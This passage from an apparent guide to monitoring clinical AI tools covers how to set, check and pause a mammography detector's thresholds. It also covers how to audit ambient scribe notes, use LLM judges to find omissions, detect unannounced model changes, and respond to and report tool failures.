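The service should change a threshold only when it knows that the images have changed and has checked that the detector still ranks cancers above healthy breasts. This requires recent cancer cases from the affected machine, which may be scarce. In Scotland, the researchers had to give the supplier 35 extra cancer cases from after the machine update to set a stable threshold. The supplier should confirm in writing that the new setting is within the intended use.

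The service should set the detector's threshold on one group of images and check it on another. Kelly and colleagues aimed to keep the detector's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. After they adjusted the thresholds, the detector narrowly met that target at one London service, but at the other its recall rate was still over five points higher than the first reader's.

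Letting software adjust the threshold every week to keep the flag rate at 10% would be a mistake, because the monitoring chart would stay flat whatever happened to the images. The threshold would also rise if more women had cancer, even though a larger share of the flags would then be correct.

### Pausing the detector

Rotalinti and colleagues recommend a warning limit that leads to an investigation and a higher limit that leads to action, which may include suspending the tool. For a service with 77 examinations a day, the limits might be:

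| Measure | Investigate | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations with no result | More than 3 in a day | More than 8 in a day, or any that appear on screen as normal |
| Scores of the 20 stored mammograms | Any change beyond the supplier's tolerance | No explanation by the end of the day |
| Weekly flags, normally 38 or 39 | A CUSUM alarm | Fewer than 21, or more than 56 with no explanation after two working days |
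| Cancers that readers found and the detector missed | Three from one machine or of one type | A review finds that the detector is missing obvious cancers |

The service should pause sooner for too few flags than for too many. Extra flags take up the readers' time and may lead to unnecessary recalls, but the readers notice them. A drop in flags makes the readers' work easier, so they are less likely to report it.

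During a pause, screening continues and two people read every mammogram without the software. A service that has replaced its second reader with a detector would need about 385 extra readings a week, so it has to arrange that cover before launch. If it doesn't, managers will be reluctant to pause the detector when they should.

The service should restart the detector only after it has found the cause, tested the repair on the fixed set and seen a normal flag rate in a week of silent running. If only one machine is at fault, the detector can keep working on images from the others.

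## Monitoring an ambient scribe in use

A scribe's errors stay hidden unless somebody compares its notes with what people said. A screening service can eventually learn from a cancer registry which cancers its detector missed, but nobody keeps an equivalent record for notes. Published monitoring has mostly measured things other than accuracy. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a programme that followed 20 clinicians through 8,527 consultations and measured documentation time and burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate. NHS England has promised guidance on evaluation and monitoring during 2026 and 2027, but for now each hospital or practice has to combine several imperfect signals.

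| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | New kinds of error, quickly | Errors that clinicians don't notice or don't report |
| Share of text edited | A change in the drafts or in how clinicians read them | Errors left in the note, and whether the edits mattered |
| Patient corrections | Wrong facts that reached the record | Errors in notes that patients never read or can't judge |
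| Random audit against the recording | The error rate | Rare errors and small changes |
| LLM judge | Wrong statements, in every note | Most omissions |

### Reports from clinicians and patients

User reports are the best way to find errors that nobody thought to look for, but they can't show how common an error is. In the hospital system that Dai and colleagues studied, most doctors sent no reports, and sleep medicine accounted for 17.2% of the safety-related comments, apparently because one sleep specialist wrote so many. If the number of reports falls, the scribe may have improved or clinicians may have given up reporting.

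Some scribes also prompt clinicians to rate each note. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratings of 1,446 real notes with the defects that LLM judges found in them. The researchers work for Suki, which sells a scribe. Notes with lower ratings tended to have more defects, but the correlation was only −0.15, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. A complaint about a particular kind of defect did not predict what the judge for that defect found. Either the ratings or the judges could be inaccurate, so a good average rating is weak evidence that notes are accurate.

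Patients can spot some errors in their notes, such as a drug they don't take or a grandmother's cancer recorded as their mother's. They are less able to judge an examination finding, and many never read their notes. In the UK, they have a right to have inaccurate information corrected. The service should log each correction request and record whether a scribe drafted the note, because staff may otherwise file the error as a typo. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* recommends labelling text that a scribe helped to write, which also lets the service count corrections to scribe notes separately.

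### What an edit rate can mean

The edit rate is the share of a note's words that the clinician changes before signing. It is easy to track because software can calculate it for every note. In the pilot Taylor reports, the supplier added up the words that doctors inserted, replaced or deleted and divided the total by the length of the final note. The median edit rate was 9.0%.

The rate weights every word equally. Changing "left" to "right" in a 200-word note counts as 0.5%, although it could prevent a biopsy of the wrong breast. Deleting a harmless 50-word paragraph from a 250-word draft, which leaves a 200-word note, counts as 25%.

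A low edit rate may mean that the draft was good or that the clinician didn't read it. Suppose two GPs each change 2% of the words. The first reads every draft and finds little to correct, while the second corrects the patient's name and signs the note without reading the rest. To tell them apart, the service has to audit their signed notes. It can also check how long each draft was open.

Clinicians' rates also differ for ordinary reasons. In Taylor's pilot, the median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% among ear, nose and throat doctors, so a service should compare each clinician with their own earlier rate. Taylor recommends tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes, because a change in either can be an early sign that doctors are reading less carefully.

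The service itself should calculate the rate from the stored drafts and signed notes. Because of technical problems, Taylor's supplier could provide note-level figures for only 960 of 7,545 notes.

### Why LLM judges miss omissions

An LLM judge can check every note against its transcript overnight. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published the most detailed test so far of whether such judges detect facts missing from a note.

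The researchers first needed notes with no omissions. They checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of simulated consultations, and every one differed materially from its transcript. So they had models list the facts in each transcript and correct the note to match, then paired each corrected note with a copy containing one error. The copy was missing a fact in 298 of the 500 pairs and had one added or altered in the other 202.

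A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it rated the faulty note lower, so guessing would score 0.50. The eight designs differed in three ways:

- whether the judge looked only for unsupported statements or also for missing facts
- whether it answered yes or no or gave a score out of 10
- whether it answered once or eight times

The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The gap remained in the two designs that were also tested with another company's model.

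A clinic has no perfect copy of each note for comparison, so it needs to know how often a judge flags faulty notes and good ones. The judge design with the best omission score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that chance could explain. Another design flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of the complete ones.

Rewording the judge's instructions helped little. Composo, the researchers' own company, instructs its judge not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that line lowered the share of omissions the judge caught from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised the share to 25.6%, but the judge still gave false alarms on 12.1% of complete notes.

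This is probably because an omission leaves no sentence in the note for the judge to check. If a note wrongly records a breast infection, the judge can search the transcript for evidence of one. But if the note leaves out the sister's breast cancer, a judge asked "Is anything missing?" doesn't know where to look.

### Checking one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues built two detectors that turn the search for omissions into specific questions, such as "Does the note say that the patient's sister had breast cancer at 44?" These are much easier to answer than the general question of what a note leaves out.

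In the first, a model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 38 per consultation, without seeing the note. A separate step removes duplicates and unsupported facts and grades the rest by importance. The software then checks whether each fact is in the note, and flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The second detector uses a single prompt that an automated search produced. The prompt tells the model to list the facts and check each one before giving a score out of 10. The software runs the prompt three times and flags the note if at least two scores are below 10.

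| | Score on added or altered content | Score on omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary designs | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| First detector, separate steps | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Second detector, single prompt | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The first detector identifies the missing fact, while the second gives only a score. Checking 10,000 notes costs about $4,500 with the first and $460 with the second. The first is poor at detecting invented content, so it needs to be used with an ordinary judge.

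The list accounts for only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of pairs, giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised its omission score from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. Averaging those verdicts loses much of the information, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. At the same false alarm rate, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

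A physician then reviewed ten notes on which the first detector and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which. The physician agreed with the detector on all ten. This is encouraging, but the physician belonged to the team that designed the detector.

Both detectors nearly always fail to flag a fact missing from one section of the note if it appears in another, such as an allergy that is in the history but not under "allergies". Of 57 such omissions, the first detector caught none and the second caught four.

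If 150 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the first detector would find about 37 of them, miss the other 113, and raise about 23 false alarms. The second would find about 55, miss 95, and raise about 53 false alarms. The absence of a flag from either detector is therefore only weak evidence that a note is complete.

### Thresholds that failed on real product notes

Those catch rates come from notes with one planted error each. Fox and colleagues also ran both detectors, with the same thresholds, on 261 notes from the three commercial scribes in their earlier census. Of these, 87 had a confirmed omission and 174 had no confirmed error.

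| | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | Other notes flagged | Per 1,000 notes, 150 with an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 51.7% | 22.4% | 78 found, 190 false alarms |
| Second detector | 85.1% | 44.2% | 128 found, 376 false alarms |
| Second detector with a new threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% | 48 found, 44 false alarms |

Both detectors caught more omissions but raised seven or eight times as many false alarms, because real notes leave out more than the corrected notes did. Some of the false alarms were probably real omissions that the census missed. Clinicians also often leave things out when they write notes themselves. The researcher Topaz told Medical Economics (2025) that they never documented about half of the problems that patients raised aloud.

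Changing the second detector's threshold made it usable again, but the researchers chose the new threshold using the same 261 notes, so it may do worse on other notes. With the original threshold, its false alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three products. Each service therefore has to set the threshold using a few hundred of its own notes that clinicians have checked, and do this again if it changes scribe.

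Gupta and colleagues had a similar experience when checking for text in the wrong section, a common complaint from Suki's users. A judge asked one broad question about misplaced text caught every planted error but also flagged 70% of the unaltered notes. Judges asked narrow questions, such as whether the history contained part of the plan, distinguished altered notes from unaltered ones much better. But when compared with clinicians' own marks, these judges found only 13% of the misplaced text, and only 24% of their flags were correct.

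A service also has to keep the judge's model, instructions and threshold the same from month to month. In the census, Fox and colleagues could make the same notes look mostly clean or mostly faulty by changing the judge's instructions. They also cite a supplier's study in which clinicians and an automated reviewer checked the same notes, and the clinicians found errors in 6.2% of them and the automated reviewer in 24.4%. If the judge has to change, the service should run the old and new versions on the same month's notes and report both results.

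### How many notes to audit

Only a random audit can estimate the error rate. Clinicians should check the sampled notes with the method used in the acceptance test before launch, listing the facts from the recording before they open the note. They should check both the draft and the signed version, because the draft shows how well the scribe works and the signed note shows what reached the patient's record.

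An audit that finds no serious errors in 300 notes can't rule out a serious error rate near 1%. If 1% of all notes had a serious error, about one in 20 audits of that size would still find none. In a group of practices that drafts 10,000 notes a month, that rate would mean 100 notes with serious errors each month.

Detecting a change takes even more notes. For a change in the error rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the number of notes needed in each period is roughly:

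$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Error rate before | Error rate after | Notes needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

Listening to 680 ten-minute consultations takes 113 hours, so few services could do it every month. Auditing 100 notes a month takes about 17 hours of listening and covers 1,200 notes a year. That is enough to detect a rise from 10% to 16% between one half-year and the next, but the service needs the faster signals to notice a modest change within weeks.

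### Sampling risky consultations more often

A purely random sample contains few of the consultations most likely to go wrong, so the service should audit extra consultations that involve a new medicine, an allergy, a telephone call or a less common accent.

A service that allows the scribe to draft notes when an interpreter is present should oversample those visits too. If the service doesn't allow this, it should use the audit to check that no such notes exist.

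Accents are harder to sample because appointment systems don't record them. The patient's first language is a rough substitute that misses regional accents, so reviewers should also note the accents they hear. Topaz's commentary, which Medical Economics discussed with him, highlighted less accurate transcription for Black patients and people with non-standard accents, but the British simulation of 70 consultations found no significant difference in errors between accents. NHS England tells services to check for themselves that the product works with different accents.

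Oversampling raises the number of errors found, so the service must reweight the results to estimate the overall rate. This invented example covers three months. Each consultation belongs to the first group in the table that fits it.

| Group | Notes drafted | Notes audited | With a critical error | Estimated faulty notes in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language not English | 1,500 | 50 | 5 (10%) | 150 |
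| Telephone | 3,000 | 50 | 8 (16%) | 480 |
| New medicine or allergy | 6,000 | 100 | 8 (8%) | 480 |
| All others | 19,500 | 100 | 2 (2%) | 390 |
| Total | 30,000 | 300 | 23 | 1,500 |

The auditors found errors in 23 of 300 notes (7.7%), but the estimated overall rate is 1,500 in 30,000, or 5.0%. The margin of error is a little over two percentage points, about the same as for a random sample of 300. The advantage of this sample is that it includes more patients from small groups. It has 50 patients whose first language wasn't English, while a random sample would have had only about 15. Even with 50, the 95% interval for that group's error rate runs from 4% to 21%, so the service should combine several quarters of data before drawing conclusions about the group.

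The sample must be random within each group. Notes that an LLM judge or a clinician has flagged also need review, but adding them to the sample would distort the estimate.

### Catching an unannounced model change

A supplier can replace a scribe's language model without changing anything on the GP's screen. The contract should require notice of such changes, but the service also needs its own way to check for them.

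The best method is to run a fixed set of test consultations through the scribe every week. Thirty acted recordings would be enough, each containing ten critical facts, with the traps from the acceptance test included. Language models can write a different note from the same recording each time, so the service should first run every recording 20 times and keep only the facts that appear in at least 19 of the 20 notes. It then runs every recording three times a week and looks for facts missing from all three notes.

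If a fact normally appears in 95% of notes, all three notes will omit it by chance about once in 8,000 checks. Checking 300 facts a week would therefore produce a false alarm about twice a year. Raising an alarm when just two of the three notes omit a fact would produce about two false alarms a week. An LLM judge can do most of this checking because clinicians have already written the list of facts it checks for.

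The set should also include statements that must not appear in the note, such as examination findings from a telephone call. A service could start with the transcripts, fact lists and method for turning the transcripts into speech that Fox and colleagues have published. Suppliers can use them too, so the service should add its own recordings and not tell the supplier which ones are tests.

Simple measurements of everyday notes can reveal a change even sooner. If note lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words, the average length of 400 notes will rarely move by more than 15 words by chance, so a sudden drop of 30 words in that average suggests that the model or its template has changed. The service can also track how long drafts take to arrive and how often each section is blank.

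### Keeping recordings for audit

Auditors need the audio because they can't find a misheard word from the transcript alone. But every stored recording is a private conversation that someone could leak or misuse.

NHS England's *Guidance for IG professionals* (information governance staff) says a service can delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor safety and accuracy. But NHS England's sample wording for patients includes "the recording will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate". A practice that uses this wording and then keeps recordings for audit would break its promise to patients.

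A reasonable compromise is to keep a small sample. When the GP signs a note, the software decides at random whether to keep its recording, with higher odds for the riskier groups. A service that audits 100 notes a month might keep 150 recordings, to allow for some it can't use, and delete the other 9,850 straight away. It deletes the sample after the audit, or after 60 days at most. The GP can't choose which recordings survive. The wording for patients could be:

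> We delete most recordings once I have checked the notes. We keep a few for up to 60 days so that another clinician can check how accurate the software is. Please tell me if you don't want us to keep yours.

The drawback of keeping only a sample is that if a patient disputes a note a month later, the recording will probably be gone. Keeping every recording for 30 days would help settle some of these disputes, but the service would then hold about 10,000 private conversations at any time. Keeping them all may be justified in the first months with a new scribe, but keeping only a sample is safer afterwards.

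UK patients can ask for a copy of any recording the service still holds. The service must then pause deletion and respond within a month. A patient who disputes a note can also ask the service to restrict the use of their data, and the service can't delete anything until it has considered the request. American patients may have weaker rights. In one of the first US rulings on the question, a Washington judge treated examination-room audio as administrative, like a doctor's handwritten notes, according to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*.

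### A monthly monitoring sheet

All these signals fit on one page, as in this example for a group of practices that drafts about 10,000 notes a month with the fictional Scribe S. The usual ranges come from the practices' own data from earlier months. NHS England asks services to watch whether any group of patients avoids care because of the scribe, so the page also includes the number of patients who decline its use.

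| Measure | November | Usual range | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version stated by the supplier | 2.0 | 2.0 | None |
| Average draft length | 228 words | 250 to 260 | Ask the supplier what changed |
| Median share of words edited | 6% | 8% to 10% | Compare with the audit |
| Drafts signed within 10 seconds of opening | 3% | 2% to 4% | None |
| Test facts missing from all three notes | 5 of 300 | 0 or 1 | Have a clinician confirm them today |
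| Notes flagged for unsupported statements | 2.1% | 1.8% to 2.4% | None |
| Notes flagged for a missing critical fact | 7.9% | 5% to 6% | Review 50 of them |
| Drafts with a critical error, last three audits | 5.0% | 3% to 7% | Show November separately |
| Signed notes with a critical error, last three audits | 3.1% | 2% to 5% | Show November separately |
| Reports from clinicians | 9 | 6 to 14 | Read them all |
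| Corrections requested by patients | 4 | 2 to 7 | Trace each error to its source |
| Patients who declined the scribe | 2.2% | 2% to 3% | Check for differences between groups |

Most of these figures are normal, but the drafts are about a tenth shorter, and five facts that the scribe used to record are missing from the test notes. The supplier has probably changed the model or its instructions without announcing a new version, and the scribe now leaves more out. GPs are editing less because there is less text to correct, so a manager who saw only the edit rate might think the scribe had improved. The audit figures still look normal because two of the three months came before the change. The group should contact the supplier the same day, warn its GPs about omissions, and audit another 100 notes from the past week.

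## Responding when a tool fails

A hospital may learn from a chart, an audit or a patient's complaint that a detector or a scribe has been making mistakes for weeks. It should decide before launch who can switch the tool off without waiting for a committee. In their July letter, NHS England and the MHRA also told boards to have clear incident-reporting arrangements, and contracts that let them address poor performance.

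The response has eight steps:

1. Protect the patient whose case revealed the error. A clinician finds out whether anyone has acted on it and stops any harmful treatment.
2. Preserve the image or recording, the tool's output, the signed report or note, and the software version and settings. Suspend automatic deletion.
3. Decide whether to pause the whole tool or only the part that failed.
4. Look for other patients with the same error.
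5. Correct the records, including every letter and list that copied the error.
6. Tell the patients.
7. Report the incident to the supplier and the outside bodies.
8. Write down the conditions for restarting.

The first three steps should happen the same day, before anyone knows the cause. The later ones can overlap. A woman whose mammogram looks suspicious on rereading needs an appointment that week, even if the search is unfinished.

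### Pausing part of a tool

Pausing only some uses of a tool is often enough. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an emergency department where software moved abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The software was not approved for children, and a child with a bleed in the brain waited several hours for a report. The radiographer had noticed the bleed but assumed the software would flag it. The department kept the software for adults and moved every child's head scan to the top of the list.

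Pausing a scribe is easier than pausing a detector, because clinicians can go back to writing notes themselves the same morning. If a fault might be affecting treatment and the hospital can't tell which patients are at risk, it should pause the whole tool.

### Six weeks of low scores

Suppose a software update to one of a screening service's four X-ray machines lowers the scores that Detector D gives its images. The share of women flagged on that machine falls from 10% to 5%, or from about ten a week to five. The drop looks like chance at first, and the monitoring chart raises an alarm only after six weeks. By then about 580 women have had mammograms on the machine. Radiologists recalled 23 of them, and the other 557 received a normal result.

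The service pauses the detector for that machine and saves the images, scores and marks. It gets the fault's start date from the machine's update log, because the fault began before the alarm.

If the hospital kept the raw images, the quickest solution is to process them with the old settings and run the detector again. This gives each woman roughly the score she should have had. If the hospital kept only the processed images, it can rank the women by the scores they already have. The detector normally flags the top 10% on this machine, which would be 58 of the 580 women, but it flagged only 29. Before the update, it would probably have flagged the 29 women with the next highest scores too.

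Suppose radiologists recalled 18 of those 58 women. The other 40 need a second look, including those whose marks a radiologist dismissed, since a score that looked borderline might have been very high before the update. In this invented example, each woman belongs to the first row that fits her:

| Reread order | Women with a normal result | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One reader wanted to recall her | 10 | Somebody saw something suspicious, and a low score may have counted against it |
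| 2 | Top 10% of scores | 40 | The detector would probably have marked most of these images |
| 3 | Next 10% of scores, or extremely dense breasts | 80 | The update may not have lowered every score equally |
| 4 | Everyone else | 427 | The scores may be in the wrong order |

The radiologists who reread the images shouldn't see the original score or decision. The service should also mix in mammograms from other machines, because readers who know that every image is under suspicion may recall too many women.

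The rereading will probably find no cancer. If 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, there are about three cancers among the 580. If the update cut the detector's sensitivity from 80% to 60%, the detector would have missed about 0.6 more cancers than usual, and the first reader, who decides before seeing any marks, might have found those anyway. Finding nothing in the first 50 images doesn't rule out a missed cancer in the other 507.

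The service should stop early only if the update preserved the order of the scores. The manufacturer of the X-ray machine may be able to process a set of images both ways so that the service can compare the two rankings. If they match closely, the service could stop after the third row. Otherwise it should reread all 557, which would cost £5,570 at £10 a reading. A service that uses the detector in place of a second reader should reread them all anyway, because most of these women have had only one human reading.

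The service should explain the fault to any woman it invites back. Deciding whether to tell the others is harder. They have a fair claim to know that their screening fell below the usual standard, but a letter sent before the rereading would worry hundreds of women and give them no answer. Writing to them afterwards, with the result, avoids most of that worry.

Before restarting the detector, the service needs to complete the repair tests and the week of silent running required for any paused detector. It should also have finished at least the first two rows and arranged for the machine's manufacturer to give notice of future updates.

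### A false diagnosis in a letter and a problem list

Suppose the woman with the breast lump has had a biopsy that found no cancer. She returns to her GP about hot flushes, and the GP mentions that "the biopsy showed no cancer". Scribe S drops the word "no". The GP misses the error and approves the note, along with a breast cancer code for her problem list (the summary of her conditions) and a referral letter to a menopause clinic. Ten days later she sees the diagnosis in her online record.

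The error could affect her treatment, because doctors generally avoid hormone replacement therapy after breast cancer. The GP checks the original biopsy report, then phones the woman and the clinic the same day.

The practice saves the draft, the signed note, the letter, the software version and the template. It also saves the recording and transcript, if they still exist, to find out which step lost the word.

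The practice then has to correct every copy:

| Where the error is | Correction |
|---|---|
| Signed note | Add a dated correction and keep the original wording readable |
| Problem list | Remove the code and record that it was an error |
| Letter to the clinic | Send a replacement that states what was wrong |
| Lists built from codes, such as a cancer register | Check that her name has gone from each one |
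| The clinic's own records | Ask the clinic to confirm its correction |

The original wording has to stay readable because somebody may later need to understand why a doctor acted on it. The method depends on the record system and local policy. The problem list needs correcting urgently because some scribes draft letters partly from the existing record, as in one of the MHRA's examples. The next letter could repeat the false diagnosis even if the scribe transcribed every word correctly.

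The replacement letter should be explicit, since a busy clinic may not notice one changed word:

> This letter replaces ours of 3 November, which wrongly said that Mrs A has had breast cancer. Her biopsy in October showed no cancer. Please correct your records, tell anyone you have passed the diagnosis to, and confirm to us by 20 November that you have done so.

The GP should tell the woman what the record said, who received it and what the practice has corrected. Calling the mistake a typo, as staff did in one of Healthwatch England's cases, would hide the scribe's part in it. The practice should also check whether the incident falls under the statutory duty of candour, which requires healthcare providers in England to be open with patients after certain safety incidents.

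Other patients may have false diagnoses too. If the group of practices has used this version for three months, it has about 30,000 notes, too many to recheck. It can start with the diagnoses that scribe-drafted notes added to problem lists. Suppose there are 900, of which 60 are cancers or other conditions that would immediately change treatment. A clinician checks those 60 against test results and specialists' letters, then the diagnoses that were included in a letter, then a random sample of the rest. Newly recorded allergies need the same check, because leaving out a "no" can create a false allergy.

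Meanwhile the group switches off the scribe's coding and letter-writing. GPs can keep using the draft notes if they check every diagnosis, but the group should pause the scribe completely if tests show that it often drops negatives. One test is to play it 300 different acted statements of negative results, though even a perfect score can't rule out a failure rate near 1%.

The group should restore the two functions only after the supplier has explained the fault and a corrected version has passed the test. GPs should then confirm each new diagnosis separately from the note, and the group should audit an extra 100 notes in the first month.

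### Where to report

| Product | England | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, or scribe that is a medical device | Manufacturer, the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme and the local incident system | Manufacturer and FDA as the device rules require, and ECRI |
| Scribe that is not a device, or a general vision-language model | Supplier and the local incident system | Supplier, ECRI and any Patient Safety Organization the hospital uses |

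Yellow Card is the MHRA's website for reporting problems with medicines and medical devices. The MHRA says that reporting a device problem there is best practice for hospitals and practices, but not a legal duty. How to report depends on the UK nation. The Royal College of Radiologists tells departments to report even if the supplier is doing so. Its definition of an adverse incident includes events that almost caused an injury and events that affected a diagnosis or treatment, so the low detector scores could qualify even if the rereading finds no missed cancer.

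Local incident systems in England feed a national database called Learn from Patient Safety Events. Hospitals shouldn't assume that a report there also reaches the MHRA. The Patient Safety Commissioner's *Mandatory Yellow Card reporting is essential to prevent harm* describes how, since 2014, a plan to share NHS England's reports directly with the MHRA had failed because the two systems' data fields did not match. The Commissioner hoped the new database would fix this.

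The gap concerns scribes that only transcribe or summarise. In 2025 the MHRA was urging GPs to report suspected inaccuracies in scribe notes through Yellow Card, according to Pulse. Since July 2026, device law has not required the suppliers of these scribes to act on such reports. A practice can still log an error such as a dropped "no" locally, but it needs a contract that requires the supplier to investigate and warn other customers.

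In August 2026, ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation in the United States, extended its Problem Reporting Network to cover suspected AI errors. The network has collected reports about medical devices and technology since 1972, and is free and confidential. Healthcare staff and organisations can report AI errors to it, including those caught before they reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, shares its findings with the sender and issues hazard reports to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators when it identifies a risk. American clinics can also use the network to report problems with an AI scribe that the FDA doesn't regulate. Reporting is voluntary, and ECRI can't order a supplier to fix anything.

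### Why reports can't give an error rate

An error rate needs the number of errors and the number of notes or images. Incident reports supply neither. Suppose two practices each sign 10,000 scribe notes:

| | Practice A | Practice B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an important error | 300 | 100 |
| Share of errors that staff report | 1% | 10% |
| Reports | 3 | 10 |

Practice B appears three times worse although it has a third of the errors. The Patient Safety Commissioner cites earlier findings that the number of reports depends on an organisation's reporting culture, not on how many incidents it has. People also tend to blame human error instead of the equipment, especially with scribes, because the clinician signed the note. *The 10% nobody is counting*, an opinion article in The Medical Republic, adds that an error corrected on screen usually goes unreported.

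The MHRA received only five Yellow Card reports about scribes in the year to the beginning of May 2026, according to the trade journal HSJ (2026). They concerned patient consent, incorrect information and errors in saving files. The new device guidance came out later, so it can't explain the low number. HSJ found that the Yellow Card website recognised only three of the 23 suppliers on NHS England's registry, although people could use a separate form for the others. The MHRA then added the other 20. Respondents to the National Commission's call for evidence also described underreporting and little awareness of Yellow Card, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post market surveillance, innovation* (2026). In September the Commission recommended improving the scheme.

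ECRI's survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance, has a similar limit. Nine per cent of respondents said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care, but this figure doesn't measure how often AI outputs caused such problems. Thirty-five per cent were unsure whether they had encountered a wrong output.

### What is known about harm to patients

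The public accounts document errors more clearly than injuries. Healthwatch England's cases show wrong drugs and diagnoses in real records. HSJ's account of the five Yellow Card reports describes no harm to a patient, and ECRI's survey doesn't report what happened when errors reached patients. The College of Radiologists' case involves a child and a delay that could have been dangerous, but the College calls it both a hypothetical illustration and an anonymised clinical example, and doesn't give the outcome. The College also cites an American College of Radiology warning about an AI tool that missed a bleed in a child's brain.

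This evidence can't show how often AI tools injure patients, or that such injuries are rare. Court records, coroners' reports and hospitals' own incident files may contain cases missing from these accounts.

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) is investigating scribes. It announced the investigation on 6 August 2026, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026). HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* gives three reasons: adoption is accelerating, the safety implications are not fully understood, and the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents may be too immature to reveal new risks. HSSIB will examine how scribes have contributed or may contribute to patient harm, what the safety risks are, and how people understand accountability for them locally and nationally.

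HSSIB uses the phrase "generic AI systems" to describe its method of analysis, not the products it will study, so the phrase does not support Mills & Reeve's expectation that the investigation will concentrate on scribes that are not medical devices. The investigation covers acute hospital care for adults, so it leaves out general practice, where scribes are already widely used. HSSIB is inviting patients, families and staff to share their experiences, and expects to publish its report in summer 2027.
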